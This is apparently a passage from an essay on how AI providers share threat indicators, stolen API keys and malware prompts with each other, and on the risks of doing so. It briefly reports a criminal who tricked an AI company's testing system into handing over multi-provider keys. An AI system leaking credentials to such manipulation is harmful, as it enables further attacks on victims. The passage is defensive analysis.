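Providers do share some information. After closing accounts that Russian-speaking criminals had used to develop malware, OpenAI gave industry partners indicators, which are technical traces, such as network addresses and file fingerprints, that help others recognize an attacker. Google publishes some of its indicators in a free collection for registered users. In the dating-app case, Anthropic gave details to the other AI companies whose models the operators were using, and to Apple and Google, whose app stores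 carried the apps.

These accounts show that sharing happens but not how well it works. They don't include how long one provider took to respond to another's discovery, or a case in which a shared indicator stopped malware from switching models. The response time matters because a program with keys for two providers can switch in seconds.

Stolen keys should be the easiest thing for providers to share. Anthropic describes a criminal who tricked an AI company's testing system into giving him its keys for several providers and immediately began using them for further attacks. A provider that discovers such a theft can tell the victim to replace all the keys, including those for competitors' models. If it finds another company's key in a malware file, it can send the key to that company without revealing anything about its own customers.

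Prompts are harder to share because they may contain private information. A provider could share only the malware's fixed wording, which researchers can often read in the file anyway. Payment and registration details are even more sensitive, and many belong to victims. A provider that receives any shared indicator should investigate the account rather than suspend it automatically. Otherwise, one company's mistake could cut an innocent customer off from every major model at once.
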